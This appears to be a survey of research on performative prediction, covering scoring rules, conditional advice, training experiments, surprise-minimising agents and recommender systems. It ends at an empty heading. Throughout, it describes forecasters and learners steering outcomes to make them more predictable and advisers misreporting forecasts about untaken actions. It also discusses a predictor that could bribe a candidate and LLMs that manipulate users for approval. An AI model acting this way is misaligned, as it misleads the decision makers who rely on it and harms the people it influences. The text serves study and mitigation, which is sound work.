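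An accurate forecast can still be far from the self-fulfilling one. The supplement by Oesterheld and colleagues gives an example in which the only self-fulfilling forecast is 80%, and the true probability falls by 0.97 points for every point the forecast falls below that. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster does best to announce 0%, which lowers the event's probability to 2.4%. This forecast is off by only 2.4 points and has an expected score of 0.952, compared with 0.68 for an honest 80%. Limiting inaccuracy alone therefore gives little protection when influence is strong.

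### A forecast that causes a bank run

In another example from the paper, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The figures below are a calculation from the paper's function, using the quadratic score.

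| Forecast of a run | True probability afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The highest-scoring forecast is a 100% chance of a bank run, which results in an actual chance of 94.6%, although an honest forecast of 10% was available. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, so the best forecast depends on how readers react to exaggeration. Raising the forecast from 90% to 100% increases the chance of a run by 4.6 percentage points, while lowering it from 10% to 0% reduces the chance by only 1.9 points. The score does not depend on whether a run is good or bad.

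The log score gives a similar result. A forecast of 100% is too risky under this rule, so the system scores best by announcing about 97%, which leads to a run about 94% of the time.

A newspaper that instead replaced each forecast with the latest observed frequency would settle at 10% if its first forecast was below 60%, and at 90% if it was above. The newspaper would be honest in either case, but whether the bank was likely to survive would depend on its first forecast.

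### Changing the scoring rule

The error depends on the steepness of G divided by its curvature, so a designer can try to make that ratio small. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential rule, in which G is proportional to e^(Kp). The ratio is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most α/K. By choosing a large enough K, the designer can make the best forecast as accurate as they want.

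However, such a score penalizes errors far more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error within one percentage point when α is 0.5, K has to be 50. A small misreport is then penalized about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. An AI system trained on such a score might learn very little about events with roughly even chances. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

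Even a forecaster with almost no error would prefer one self-fulfilling forecast over another. In the bank example, an exponential rule with a large K leads to a forecast near 90%. Its mirror image, which gives higher scores for low probabilities, leads to a forecast near 10%. A designer who wanted to protect the bank could pick the mirror image, but would have to know beforehand which outcome is better.

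With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. In the proof, each possible three-way forecast is a point in a triangle, and contour lines join the points that have the same best attainable score. A response can be constructed so that moving the forecast along a contour shifts the true probabilities toward a contour with a higher score. The forecaster gains by moving the forecast, and so reports the wrong probabilities. Every proper rule has contours, so a response like this exists for every proper rule.

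That theorem rules out a perfect solution, but a good one may still exist. When influence is weak, the proof shows only that an error of about 1.3% of the influence strength is unavoidable. The quadratic score allows errors many times larger, and the theorem doesn't establish how much a better rule could reduce them.

To get some idea of typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. They found the best forecast under the quadratic score for 948 of them; the other 52 took too long to compute. The average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, roughly what results from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. The error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the self-fulfilling forecast was (0.41) than with the strength of influence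 (0.31). Influence was strong in most of these random responses, so the average is a poor guide to the error of a forecaster whose audience hardly reacts.

Another approach gives up on scoring each outcome separately. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose to score only the gap between the forecast and the probability it brings about. The true probability is unknown, but whoever runs the scoring can estimate the gap from repeated outcomes. For n similar cases with the same forecast, the estimated penalty is

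(observed frequency − forecast)² − observed frequency × (1 − observed frequency)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in the observed frequency. If the forecast is 70% and 74 of 100 visitors click, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0019, so the data give no evidence of an error. Under this score, the optimal predictor in the coin example loses its advantage, because its forecast is still wrong by 6.7 points and the extra certainty it creates no longer improves its score.

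This scoring method directly removes the incentive to make outcomes more predictable, but it needs at least two outcomes from the same forecast, and a particular bank fails or survives only once. It also makes the forecaster indifferent between self-fulfilling forecasts. If forecasts of 10% and 90% were both self-fulfilling, both would have an expected penalty of zero, so the score would give the forecaster no reason to cause or avoid a run.

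### Advice about which action to take

A forecaster can sometimes keep a forecast from affecting its own accuracy by making a separate forecast for each possible response. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast that gives one overall chance of many infections will then be wrong, because a high chance leads to distancing and a low one does not. But the forecaster can instead say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements are true whatever the government does, provided the forecast affects infections only through the government's choice about distancing.

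The forecasts still influence which action the government takes, which brings the incentive back. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied the problem in 2010, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) retells their example. A decision maker wants a good outcome and asks an adviser about two actions. The first gives a good outcome half the time, and the second only a quarter of the time. The decision maker takes whichever action looks better and pays the adviser the log score for the forecast about that action.

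| Adviser's report on the first action | Report on the second | Action taken | Chance of a good outcome | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | First | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | Second | 25% | −0.562 |

The adviser gains by making the better action look worse than it is, because the other action is more predictable. The false report goes unpenalized, since nobody takes the better action and sees how it turns out. The forecast for the other action is perfectly accurate, so the adviser would look excellent if judged by past forecasts and outcomes.

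Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single adviser if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify in advance which ones are good. Boeken and colleagues extend the problem to other ways of reacting to forecasts. If accurate forecasts would lead people to an action whose outcome is hard to predict, an adviser may gain by misreporting its forecast even for the action that people take. The usual scoring rules therefore cannot guarantee honest conditional forecasts in general.

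Hudson's hypothetical hospital shows how much harm such advice could do. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the predictor gives a single figure, its most accurate forecast is 70%, the highest that does not trigger the extra care. These patients then go without it, and 90% of them die, 20 points more than forecast.

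Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care does not help. An honest predictor would report a 20% risk with extra care and 90% without it, and the hospital would provide the care, giving an expected squared error of 0.16. If the predictor forecasts that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it, and the accurate 90% forecast for patients without extra care has an expected squared error of 0.09. Both versions assume a predictor that looks for the best score. In the single-forecast version, a model that engineers repeatedly refit would swing back and forth around 70%.

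A decision maker with a single adviser can still get good advice by using an asymmetric scoring rule. One method pays the adviser in proportion to how good the outcome is, so the adviser gains by recommending the best action. This does not ensure an accurate forecast, so Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy. In the two-action example, suppose the adviser gets 1 for a good outcome, plus 0.2 times an accuracy score of 1 minus the squared error. Honest advice earns 0.65 on average, and steering the decision maker to the second action earns at most 0.4125. The bonus does not distort the recommendation because it is too small to make up for a worse outcome. But the decision maker has to put a value on every outcome and know roughly how much the actions differ in expected value.

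Another method keeps the ordinary score but has the decision maker choose at random, giving every action some chance. If the score is then divided by the probability of the action taken, the predictor gets its best expected score by reporting honestly. A hospital using this method would sometimes have to withhold care that it knew a patient needed.

### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson shows that two or more advisers with the same information can solve the problem under a symmetric rule. Each adviser's score is an ordinary strictly proper score minus the average score of the others:

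adviser's score = own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the other advisers.

The advisers' scores always add up to zero. For each action, the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast any adviser gives, then takes the action that looks best.

When each adviser is judged by the difference between their score and the other's, any gain from a more predictable world cancels out. In the two-action example, two honest advisers each have an expected log score of −0.693 if the decision maker takes the first action and −0.562 if the decision maker takes the second. The expected difference between their scores is zero either way, so neither adviser has a reason to prefer one action. Once the action is fixed, an adviser cannot change the other's score and can improve their own only by being accurate.

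Lying also gives the other adviser a chance to gain. If one adviser falsely reports 20% for the first action, the other can report the true 50%. The decision maker uses the more favourable forecast and takes that action. The honest adviser then gains 0.223 on average, and the dishonest one loses the same amount. If one adviser instead exaggerates the second action's chances to 60%, the decision maker takes that action, and the honest adviser gains 0.253.

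Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action and gets accurate forecasts about it in every equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing their own report. The advisers have no reason to lie about other actions, but nothing strictly requires them to be accurate about those either. With two advisers, averaging the forecasts also works for a decision maker with ordinary preferences.

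A uniqueness theorem shows that a symmetric rule can achieve this only if it has the zero-sum form, apart from an extra term that depends only on the other advisers' forecasts. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem does not cover rules that use the decision maker's own values, such as the rule that adds an accuracy bonus to a payment for good outcomes.

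The actions have to be described in enough detail that the adviser cannot influence how they are carried out. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about their dishes. The adviser can still affect which dish the diner orders, and so how predictable the meal is. Listing every dish at every restaurant removes this influence but creates many options. Hudson proves that the decision maker can find the best one by repeatedly splitting the list in half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

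The assumption that the advisers know the same things is harder to meet. Suppose one adviser knows nothing and reports 50% for both actions, and the decision maker averages the two forecasts. An informed adviser who reports honestly expects a score of zero. If that adviser instead reports 10% for the first action and the true 25% for the second, the averages become 30% and 37.5%. The decision maker then takes the second action, and the informed adviser gains 0.131. The ignorant adviser's score is the same whatever happens, so it no longer cancels the gain from predictability.

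Hudson, who also tested the rule in small training runs, suggests that the problem is less serious when both forecasts come from the same model. Two copies would know the same things, but each would have to treat the other's forecast as fixed. A copy that expected the other always to match its report would expect a score of zero whatever it reported, so the competition would give it no reason to be accurate.

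In an online discussion of an early version, a commenter proposed a simpler arrangement. One adviser recommends an action and receives a reward based on how good the outcome is, while another forecasts the result and receives an ordinary accuracy score. This works even if the two have different information. Hudson objected that defining a good outcome is difficult, and that a system rewarded for meeting the definition might exploit its flaws. The commenter replied that judging one outcome afterwards should be easier than comparing whole sets of probabilities, and that advisers could learn to make those sets look attractive to a human. Hudson thought it safer for people to see the probable consequences before choosing.

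The commenter granted that zero-sum scoring has one advantage. The simpler arrangement requires a decision maker who wants the best outcome on average, while zero-sum scoring also suits someone who, for example, cares especially about avoiding disasters. The simpler arrangement looks more practical for a hospital that can record whether patients survive. Zero-sum scoring is more useful when people can recognise a better prospect but cannot write a reliable formula for it.

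### Incentives to cause surprises

Prediction markets also compare forecasters with each other, but they can reward someone for making the world less predictable. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins costs 90 cents, and one that pays $1 if the candidate loses costs 10 cents. A trader who could secretly decide the election would make 10 cents per contract by making the candidate win and 90 cents by making the candidate lose. A lone forecaster with the same power would get a perfect accuracy score either way.

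Most traders lack the power over events needed to profit from an upset in this way. Small traders who influence events only through the market's forecast have little reason to distort it. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market whose forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and in which each trader receives a proper score. Under the quadratic score, a trader with 1% of the weight misreports the probability of a yes-or-no event by at most a quarter of a percentage point when the influence strength is 0.5. If every trader is small, the market's forecast is close to self-fulfilling. A large trader can still distort it, and when one does, the small traders' own forecasts are more accurate than the market's.

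Hudson's rule also scores advisers against each other, so a reader asked whether they might gain by making the world more random. Hudson answered that they would not, because a less predictable outcome lowers every adviser's accuracy score equally. These losses cancel when the scores are compared, as do the gains from a more predictable outcome.

Another reader imagined a presidential election that everyone expects Bob to win. One predictor bribes Bob to drop out and then forecasts a victory for his opponent, Alice. Hudson agreed that predictors that could also act in other ways would have this incentive, but noted that a purely predictive model can only make predictions. The cancellation also depends on shared information, and here only one predictor knows about the bribe. Zero-sum scoring therefore suits a system that can only forecast. If the system can also send messages, spend money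 or place trades, the same competition could reward it for causing an event that its rivals do not expect.

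## Training experiments: which learning methods act on the incentive

A scoring rule determines which forecast would score best, but training may never move a model toward that forecast. Steven Byrnes made this objection in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a post about models that learn by predicting hidden parts of their data, as language models do. Most such models learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on examples the model has just seen. Because each update depends only on past examples, Byrnes argued, if a model happened to pick up a habit of making its future data easier to predict, later updates would be as likely to remove the habit as to keep it.

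The coin example shows exactly what gradient descent leaves out. With p for the forecast, q for the true probability and α for the influence strength, a small rise in the forecast changes the expected squared error at the rate

2(p − q) + α(1 − 2p).

The first term is due to learning and the second to steering. Ordinary training computes only the first, because the recorded clicks don't change with the forecast. At the stable forecast of 0.75, p equals q, so the first term is zero and training stops. The second term is −0.1, so a higher forecast would lower the loss, but the data don't show this.

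A model trained in the ordinary way can still change what people do. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied too heavily on a model's predictions. After engineers retrained the model on those cases, which its own predictions had influenced, its false alarm rate rose and its score got worse.

Byrnes's argument also assumes that engineers choose the training data and their order in advance. He later added a note saying that he was less confident in the argument. Experiments can test what happens without that condition, or with a method other than gradient descent.

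### Incentives that a learner does not act on

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the first experiments and precisely defines hidden and revealed incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. A training method that does not account for which users return the next day keeps this incentive hidden, while one that compares recommenders after weeks of use may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, because learning which articles drive people away could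 be too difficult.

Hidden incentives are common in machine learning. Any model would score better on a test if it memorised the answers, but engineers keep the test out of the training data, so the model never learns to do this.

These definitions make it hard to interpret an experiment in which the learner does not steer. Its training method may hide the incentive, or the learner may be too weak to find the strategy. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" in which steering is so easy that a learner should find it if its training method reveals the incentive.

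### Giving up accuracy now for certainty later

In the first test, the learner forecasts two numbers, A and B, at every step. Both are random with an average of zero, so the most accurate forecast for each is zero. But if the learner's forecast for B is above 0.5, A is exactly zero at the next step.

A forecast just above 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to B's expected squared error but removes all of A's variance from the next step's loss. If A and B each have a variance of 1, a learner that always forecasts zero has an expected loss of 2 per step, and one that keeps its forecast for B just above 0.5 has an expected loss of about 1.25. This is a very simple form of the predictability incentive, since the gain comes entirely from reduced uncertainty.

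Gradient descent passes the test because its updates don't account for this gain. Each update depends on the errors at the current step, which pull the forecast for B toward zero. The gain appears one step later, only as a smaller error for A, and no update links it to the earlier forecast for B.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The method trains many learners at once. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the parameters and settings of the worst fifth of the learners with those of learners from the best fifth. It also makes random changes to every learner's settings.

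With this addition, learners often failed the test. The method ranked them by their loss on the last step of each interval. A learner that had just forecast more than 0.5 for B had no error for A, so it tended to rank well and spread through the population. The loss function was the same, and each learner still used gradient descent. The only change was that another process now chose between learners after their forecasts had taken effect.

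Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to do unusually well by steering, and short intervals give the method more chances to copy it.

### Learners that should ignore the future

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

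| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues gave the learners the goal of maximising only the current reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting.

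This game tests whether a learner that is supposed to be myopic will give up some of its score now to earn more later. A recommender would have to do the same to narrow a viewer's tastes over many visits, although nothing in the game itself becomes easier to predict.

An ordinary reinforcement learning method, which learns from rewards by trial and error, passed the test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations, the learners often cooperated. This may be because population-based training evaluates learners over more than one step. To check this, the researchers replaced it with a process that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over each interval. Learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

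Population-based training, however, led to cooperation even when it compared the learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation explains this. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably earning the higher rewards in the bottom row of the table. A learner that switches to defecting gains half a point for one step and then drops to −0.5, below the learners that are still cooperating. Selection on a single step's reward can therefore favour learners whose past behaviour improved their present situation.

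The same correlation alone can mislead a learner. Q-learning is a method that estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In three of five runs of the paper's main example, a Q-learner that was supposed to ignore the future kept cooperating on about 80 to 90% of its moves. Whenever its estimate for defecting rose above its estimate for cooperating, it defected repeatedly and earned −0.5 each time, which pulled the estimate for defecting back down. The two estimates stayed close, and the learner never settled on defecting.

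The appendix makes this result look weaker. In a larger set of 30 runs, which includes the original five, only ten ended in persistent cooperation. The experimenters also had to make the first state cooperative and give the learner an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and earning −0.5. Without this setup, every learner ended up defecting. Where cooperation took hold, it continued when the experimenters extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

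The Q-learning result is therefore poor evidence that steering is common, but it does show that a learner set to ignore the future won't necessarily do so.

### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with a method called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up some of its score to improve one copy, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. This puts the first learner at a disadvantage in a population where learners compete to be copied.

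Context swapping brought behaviour in both tests close to what it had been without population-based training, and with it no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. It worked less well in small populations with very short intervals between comparisons. When ten learners were compared after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The third experiment, which is closer to the worry about recommenders, simulates a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more likely to return if the top article interests them and less likely if it doesn't. Their interest in that type of article grows either way. Krueger and colleagues based this last rule on studies in which repeated exposure to a false story made people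 more likely to believe it.

One experiment compared recommenders trained to predict clicks with and without population-based training, using 20 recommenders at a time and repeating the comparison 20 times. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and made users' interests change both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left.

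The simulation's rules make users change under any training method, so the evidence for steering is the additional change under population-based training. A recommender that learns faster might also affect its users sooner, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy, but less below it. This suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders can benefit from the incentive, perhaps because a weak one has more to gain from learning to predict the users it already has.

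The size of the effect is weak evidence about real news services, because the result held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and people's loyalty to the service changed faster than their interests. The loss of nine types of user also doesn't mean that anyone's tastes became narrower. An audience can become more uniform because some people leave, even if those who stay don't change.

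In the news service experiment, context swapping made no clear difference to how much the users changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mostly slowed down learning. In the two unit tests, every copy of the environment follows the same simple rules, so a learner can move between copies easily. The copies of the news service become different as their users change, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit another. A company that rotated recommenders among groups of users would probably have the same problem.

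### Training a model through people's decisions

Population-based training reveals the incentive indirectly, by selecting among learners. Hudson tried a more direct method in a small simulation, letting gradient descent calculate how a forecast changes a decision.

In the simulation, a decision maker chooses among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probability of each outcome, given the action and eight variables describing the situation. The model forecasts the outcome of every action, and the decision maker is more likely to take actions that look better according to the forecasts. The model then gets a log score for its forecast about the action taken.

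Write πₐ for the probability that the decision maker takes action a, and Sₐ for the model's expected score if that happens. A small update to the model changes its overall expected score by

sum over actions of (πₐ × change in Sₐ) + sum over actions of (Sₐ × change in πₐ).

Hudson's model trained on both sums. The first rewards the model for forecasting each action's outcome better, and the second rewards it for moving the decision maker toward actions where it already scores well.

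At first, the model's forecasts improved for all eight actions. Then accuracy on the chosen actions kept rising, while average accuracy across all eight fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. The model's forecasts for the other actions were wrong in ways that kept the decision maker from choosing them.

Hudson explains why the problem gets worse as training continues. When the forecast for an action is very inaccurate, the model would score badly if the decision maker chose that action, so training pushes the model to make the action look less attractive. Training also discourages corrections that would make the action more likely to be chosen, so an early mistake can become permanent.

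Zero-sum scoring, in which a model's score is its accuracy minus that of a competitor, prevented this. Hudson tried two versions. In one, the model competed against an identical copy of itself, which training treated as fixed. In the other, the model made two slightly different forecasts because a random part of the network was switched off each time. In both versions, accuracy on both chosen and unchosen actions kept improving, as did the decision maker's results.

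In a second experiment, Hudson took a model that had already learned to steer and tried to train the behaviour out of it. One method cut the gradient through the decision, which removes the second sum and leaves only the reward for better forecasts. Competition against an identical copy had almost the same effect. In the formula, the two scores are equal for every action, so their difference is zero and the second sum disappears.

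Competition between two slightly different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely than cutting the gradient did, and it left the decision maker better off. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecast gains if the decision maker takes the action they disagree about. This rewards the model for correcting forecasts that had made actions look bad. But the advantage of using slightly different forecasts over identical copies was not statistically significant, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

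The simulation shows that gradient descent will act on the incentive if the gradient calculation includes people's responses to the predictions. An engineer would normally have to include them on purpose, since a person's decision is not a formula that training software can differentiate. Some performative prediction methods do this by estimating the responses.

### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprises

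In another line of research, the stated goal is a predictable world. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for reaching states similar to those they had already seen. An agent keeps a running statistical model of the states it has visited in the current episode, and its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the new state. This reward is the log score for a forecast, but the agent can also act to make the forecast come true.

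The agent can raise its reward by going to familiar states, or by changing what counts as familiar so that later states are less surprising. Berseth and colleagues gave the agent the current parameters of its own statistical model so that it could plan for the second effect.

With no other reward, these agents learned some useful skills. In Tetris, where randomly chosen blocks pile up unless the player clears them, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing. It did about as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In two versions of the video game Doom, agents learned to avoid enemies' fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to keep its balance while objects hit it. Agents rewarded for finding new states did badly at these tasks, and the humanoid trained that way threw itself off the cliff.

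The agents could also accept surprises now to avoid more of them later. In one maze, enemies chased the agent until it found a door to a safe room, and the doors moved between episodes. The trained agent searched for the doors, although searching was more surprising at first than staying where it was. It needed an extra reward for exploration to discover this strategy.

These skills came from environments that became disorderly or dangerous if the agent did nothing. Berseth and colleagues note that in a static environment, an agent may find a trivial way to avoid surprises, so they expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games. Whether the objective leads to skilled play therefore depends on what else is happening in the environment.

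Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated a similar point about the free energy principle, a theory that living things act to reduce surprise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that if this were the goal, "you would stay in a dark room and never come out". *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes this passage and disputes it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the usual reply, that surprise depends on what an organism expects. An animal that expects food and water would find a dark room with no food very surprising. This reply works less well for Berseth and colleagues' agents, which begin each episode with almost no expectations. When the researchers did give an agent expectations, by starting its model with a picture of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to match.

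An online platform is more like Tetris than a dark room, since new videos and users keep arriving. But a forecaster can act only through its forecasts, whereas these agents could move blocks or walk through doors. The nearest application to people's habits is *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), which added a small reward for predictability to an agent that managed simulated energy use. Energy use became more consistent than under the same agent without the extra reward.

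### Could a predictor steer without being trained to?

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if nobody passes a gradient through people's decisions:

- The model searches through possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, either because engineers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
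- A model learns only from historical data, but what it learned leads it to steer once its forecasts can affect outcomes.
- Developers create powerful models by a process that does not use gradients at all.

Krueger and colleagues' experiments support the second route. Companies often do something similar when they test two recommenders on separate groups of users and keep the more accurate one. If the test lasts long enough for users to change, a recommender could win because its users became easier to predict. Comparing two or three models every few months would exert much less selection pressure than comparing hundreds of learners every few steps. In the experiments, small populations and long intervals between comparisons made steering rarer. The first and third routes have less evidence. Hudson's simulation doesn't test either, because it gives the model the gradient directly.

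John_Maxwell argued that the first route would require a predictor to understand that it is a predictor, and that ordinary training does not produce this understanding. A model cannot use its own forecast as an input while it is still computing that forecast. If it tried to simulate itself, the simulation would contain another simulation, and so on without end.

A commenter called evhub replied that training favours simple models. In evhub's view, if the data included enough information about the predictor, a model would have to both make forecasts and represent the system that makes them. Using the same machinery for both tasks would be simpler, and would give the model a representation of itself. Maxwell answered that most training data contain nothing about the model. He argued that even a model that was very good at predicting its own outputs might treat them like any other pattern.

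Vanessa Kosoy showed in the same discussion that a predictor can end up at a self-fulfilling forecast without any model of itself. Her predictor announces either A or B on each round, at random, according to how often it expects each one. It assumes that its announcements have no effect. In fact, when it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it announces B, B always happens. Suppose it currently announces B with frequency f. Then B happens with frequency

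f + 0.01(1 − f),

which is always slightly more than f unless f is already 1. The predictor learns from these outcomes and announces B a little more often, until it announces nothing else. At that point the outcome is completely predictable.

A small change to the example shows that ordinary learning does not always lead to the most predictable outcome. Suppose that B happens 98% of the time when the predictor announces B and 1% of the time when it announces A. The predictor would be right most often if it always announced A. Instead, the frequency of B settles where f = 0.01(1 − f) + 0.98f, which gives one-third. The predictor continues to announce B on a third of the rounds, although that makes the outcome less predictable overall. The learning rule follows the observed frequencies, which happen to lead to certainty in Kosoy's version.

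Maxwell's follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes another way to reach a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose a model predicts the future by writing a story and revising it until it is consistent. If the story includes another forecaster that has always been right, the model will revise both that forecaster's prediction and the ending until they agree. This procedure doesn't favour the most predictable ending, although one that discards stories with many uncertain steps might.

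Byrnes argued for a similar possibility in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, the post that led him to doubt his earlier one. Suppose an engineer asks a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then trains it on articles about whichever material it names. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, a model that looks ahead for a plausible continuation might name hematite because the text that follows would be easier to predict.

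The commenter interstice answered that this would be a mistake in the model's reasoning. If the model is sure that a pyrite answer leads to pyrite articles, the fact that those articles are confusing is no evidence against pyrite. Byrnes accepted this but thought a model using rough shortcuts could still make the mistake, as people do. Interstice also pointed out that gradient descent would discourage an answer that was wrong in itself, even if it made the later text easier to predict.

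How people use a model after training can also matter. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to pyrite, split equally among 500 possible articles, and 40% to hematite, with only one possible article. If the software picks the most likely sequence, it will choose the hematite article, because each pyrite article has a probability of only 0.12%. If it samples sequences according to their probabilities, as interstice recommended, it will choose pyrite 60% of the time. Picking the most likely sequence favours predictable continuations even though the model's probabilities are correct and training gave the model no incentive to steer.

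### Language models

Byrnes asked readers to test whether language models make such manipulative predictions. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on outcomes that its forecasts affect and then measured whether those outcomes became easier to predict.

Recent research on forecasting with language models mostly avoids the predictability incentive by using events that are already over. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a model researches a past event and reports a probability at several points in its timeline, each time with access only to articles published by that date. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains models with reinforcement learning in a similar setting and scores each probability against the final outcome, which the model cannot see. The forecasts come too late to change anything, so the incentive is absent however powerful the learning method is.

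Live training may be different. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) cites FutureWorld, a system that rewards forecasting agents according to real events as they happen. If people acted on such forecasts before the events were decided, the reward would depend partly on the forecasts' influence. Reinforcement learning could then favour forecasts that made events more certain, although a research model that nobody consults would have almost no influence on events.

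*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closer to the case where a model affects what it predicts. It trains an assistant to write a draft, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft before showing it. Because the reply depends on the draft, the assistant could make its predictions more accurate by writing drafts that always get the same reply. But the training treats each draft as fixed and compares the predicted reply with the reply to that draft, using a simulated user for drafts the real user never sees. Like cutting the gradient in Hudson's simulation, this method rewards the assistant for predicting replies without directly rewarding it for making them predictable.

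*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies language models that learn from people they influence, but the reward is the user's approval. A model can gain approval through flattery that makes the user's behaviour less predictable, so manipulation in this setting would not show that the model was acting on the incentive to make people more predictable.

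An assistant like the one in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* could provide a direct test. Researchers could train one version with the draft held fixed and another that is also rewarded when its predictions about the user come true. They could then train a new predictor from scratch on the replies each version receives. If the new predictor did better on replies to the second version, those replies would have become easier to predict, and the assistant's own forecasting skill could not explain the difference.

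## Simulated recommenders and users whose tastes change

Stuart Russell made the best-known claim that real platforms are already making people more predictable. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that companies typically design social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Researchers have explored parts of this claim in simulations, where they program both the users and the recommender.

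### Russell's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A platform trains an algorithm to get as many clicks as possible.
2. The items that the algorithm shows people change what they want.
3. Predictable people bring in more clicks, because the platform can show them items they are likely to click on.
4. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
5. The algorithm therefore learns to make people more predictable, which often means more extreme.

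The last step requires a non-myopic algorithm, since tastes take time to change. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell ties the effect to algorithms that pursue a long-term objective. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe a growing use of reinforcement learning to increase long-term engagement, including work led by YouTube and Meta.

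*Is There Evidence That Recommender Systems Are Changing...*, a forum post, accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change people like this, but doubted that current ones do. It argued that changing someone's tastes is hard, so the gain would be tiny compared with random variation in clicks and with the gain from showing people what they already like. It also distinguished new tastes from new information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may start clicking on its videos even though their tastes haven't changed.

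### Clicks and accuracy

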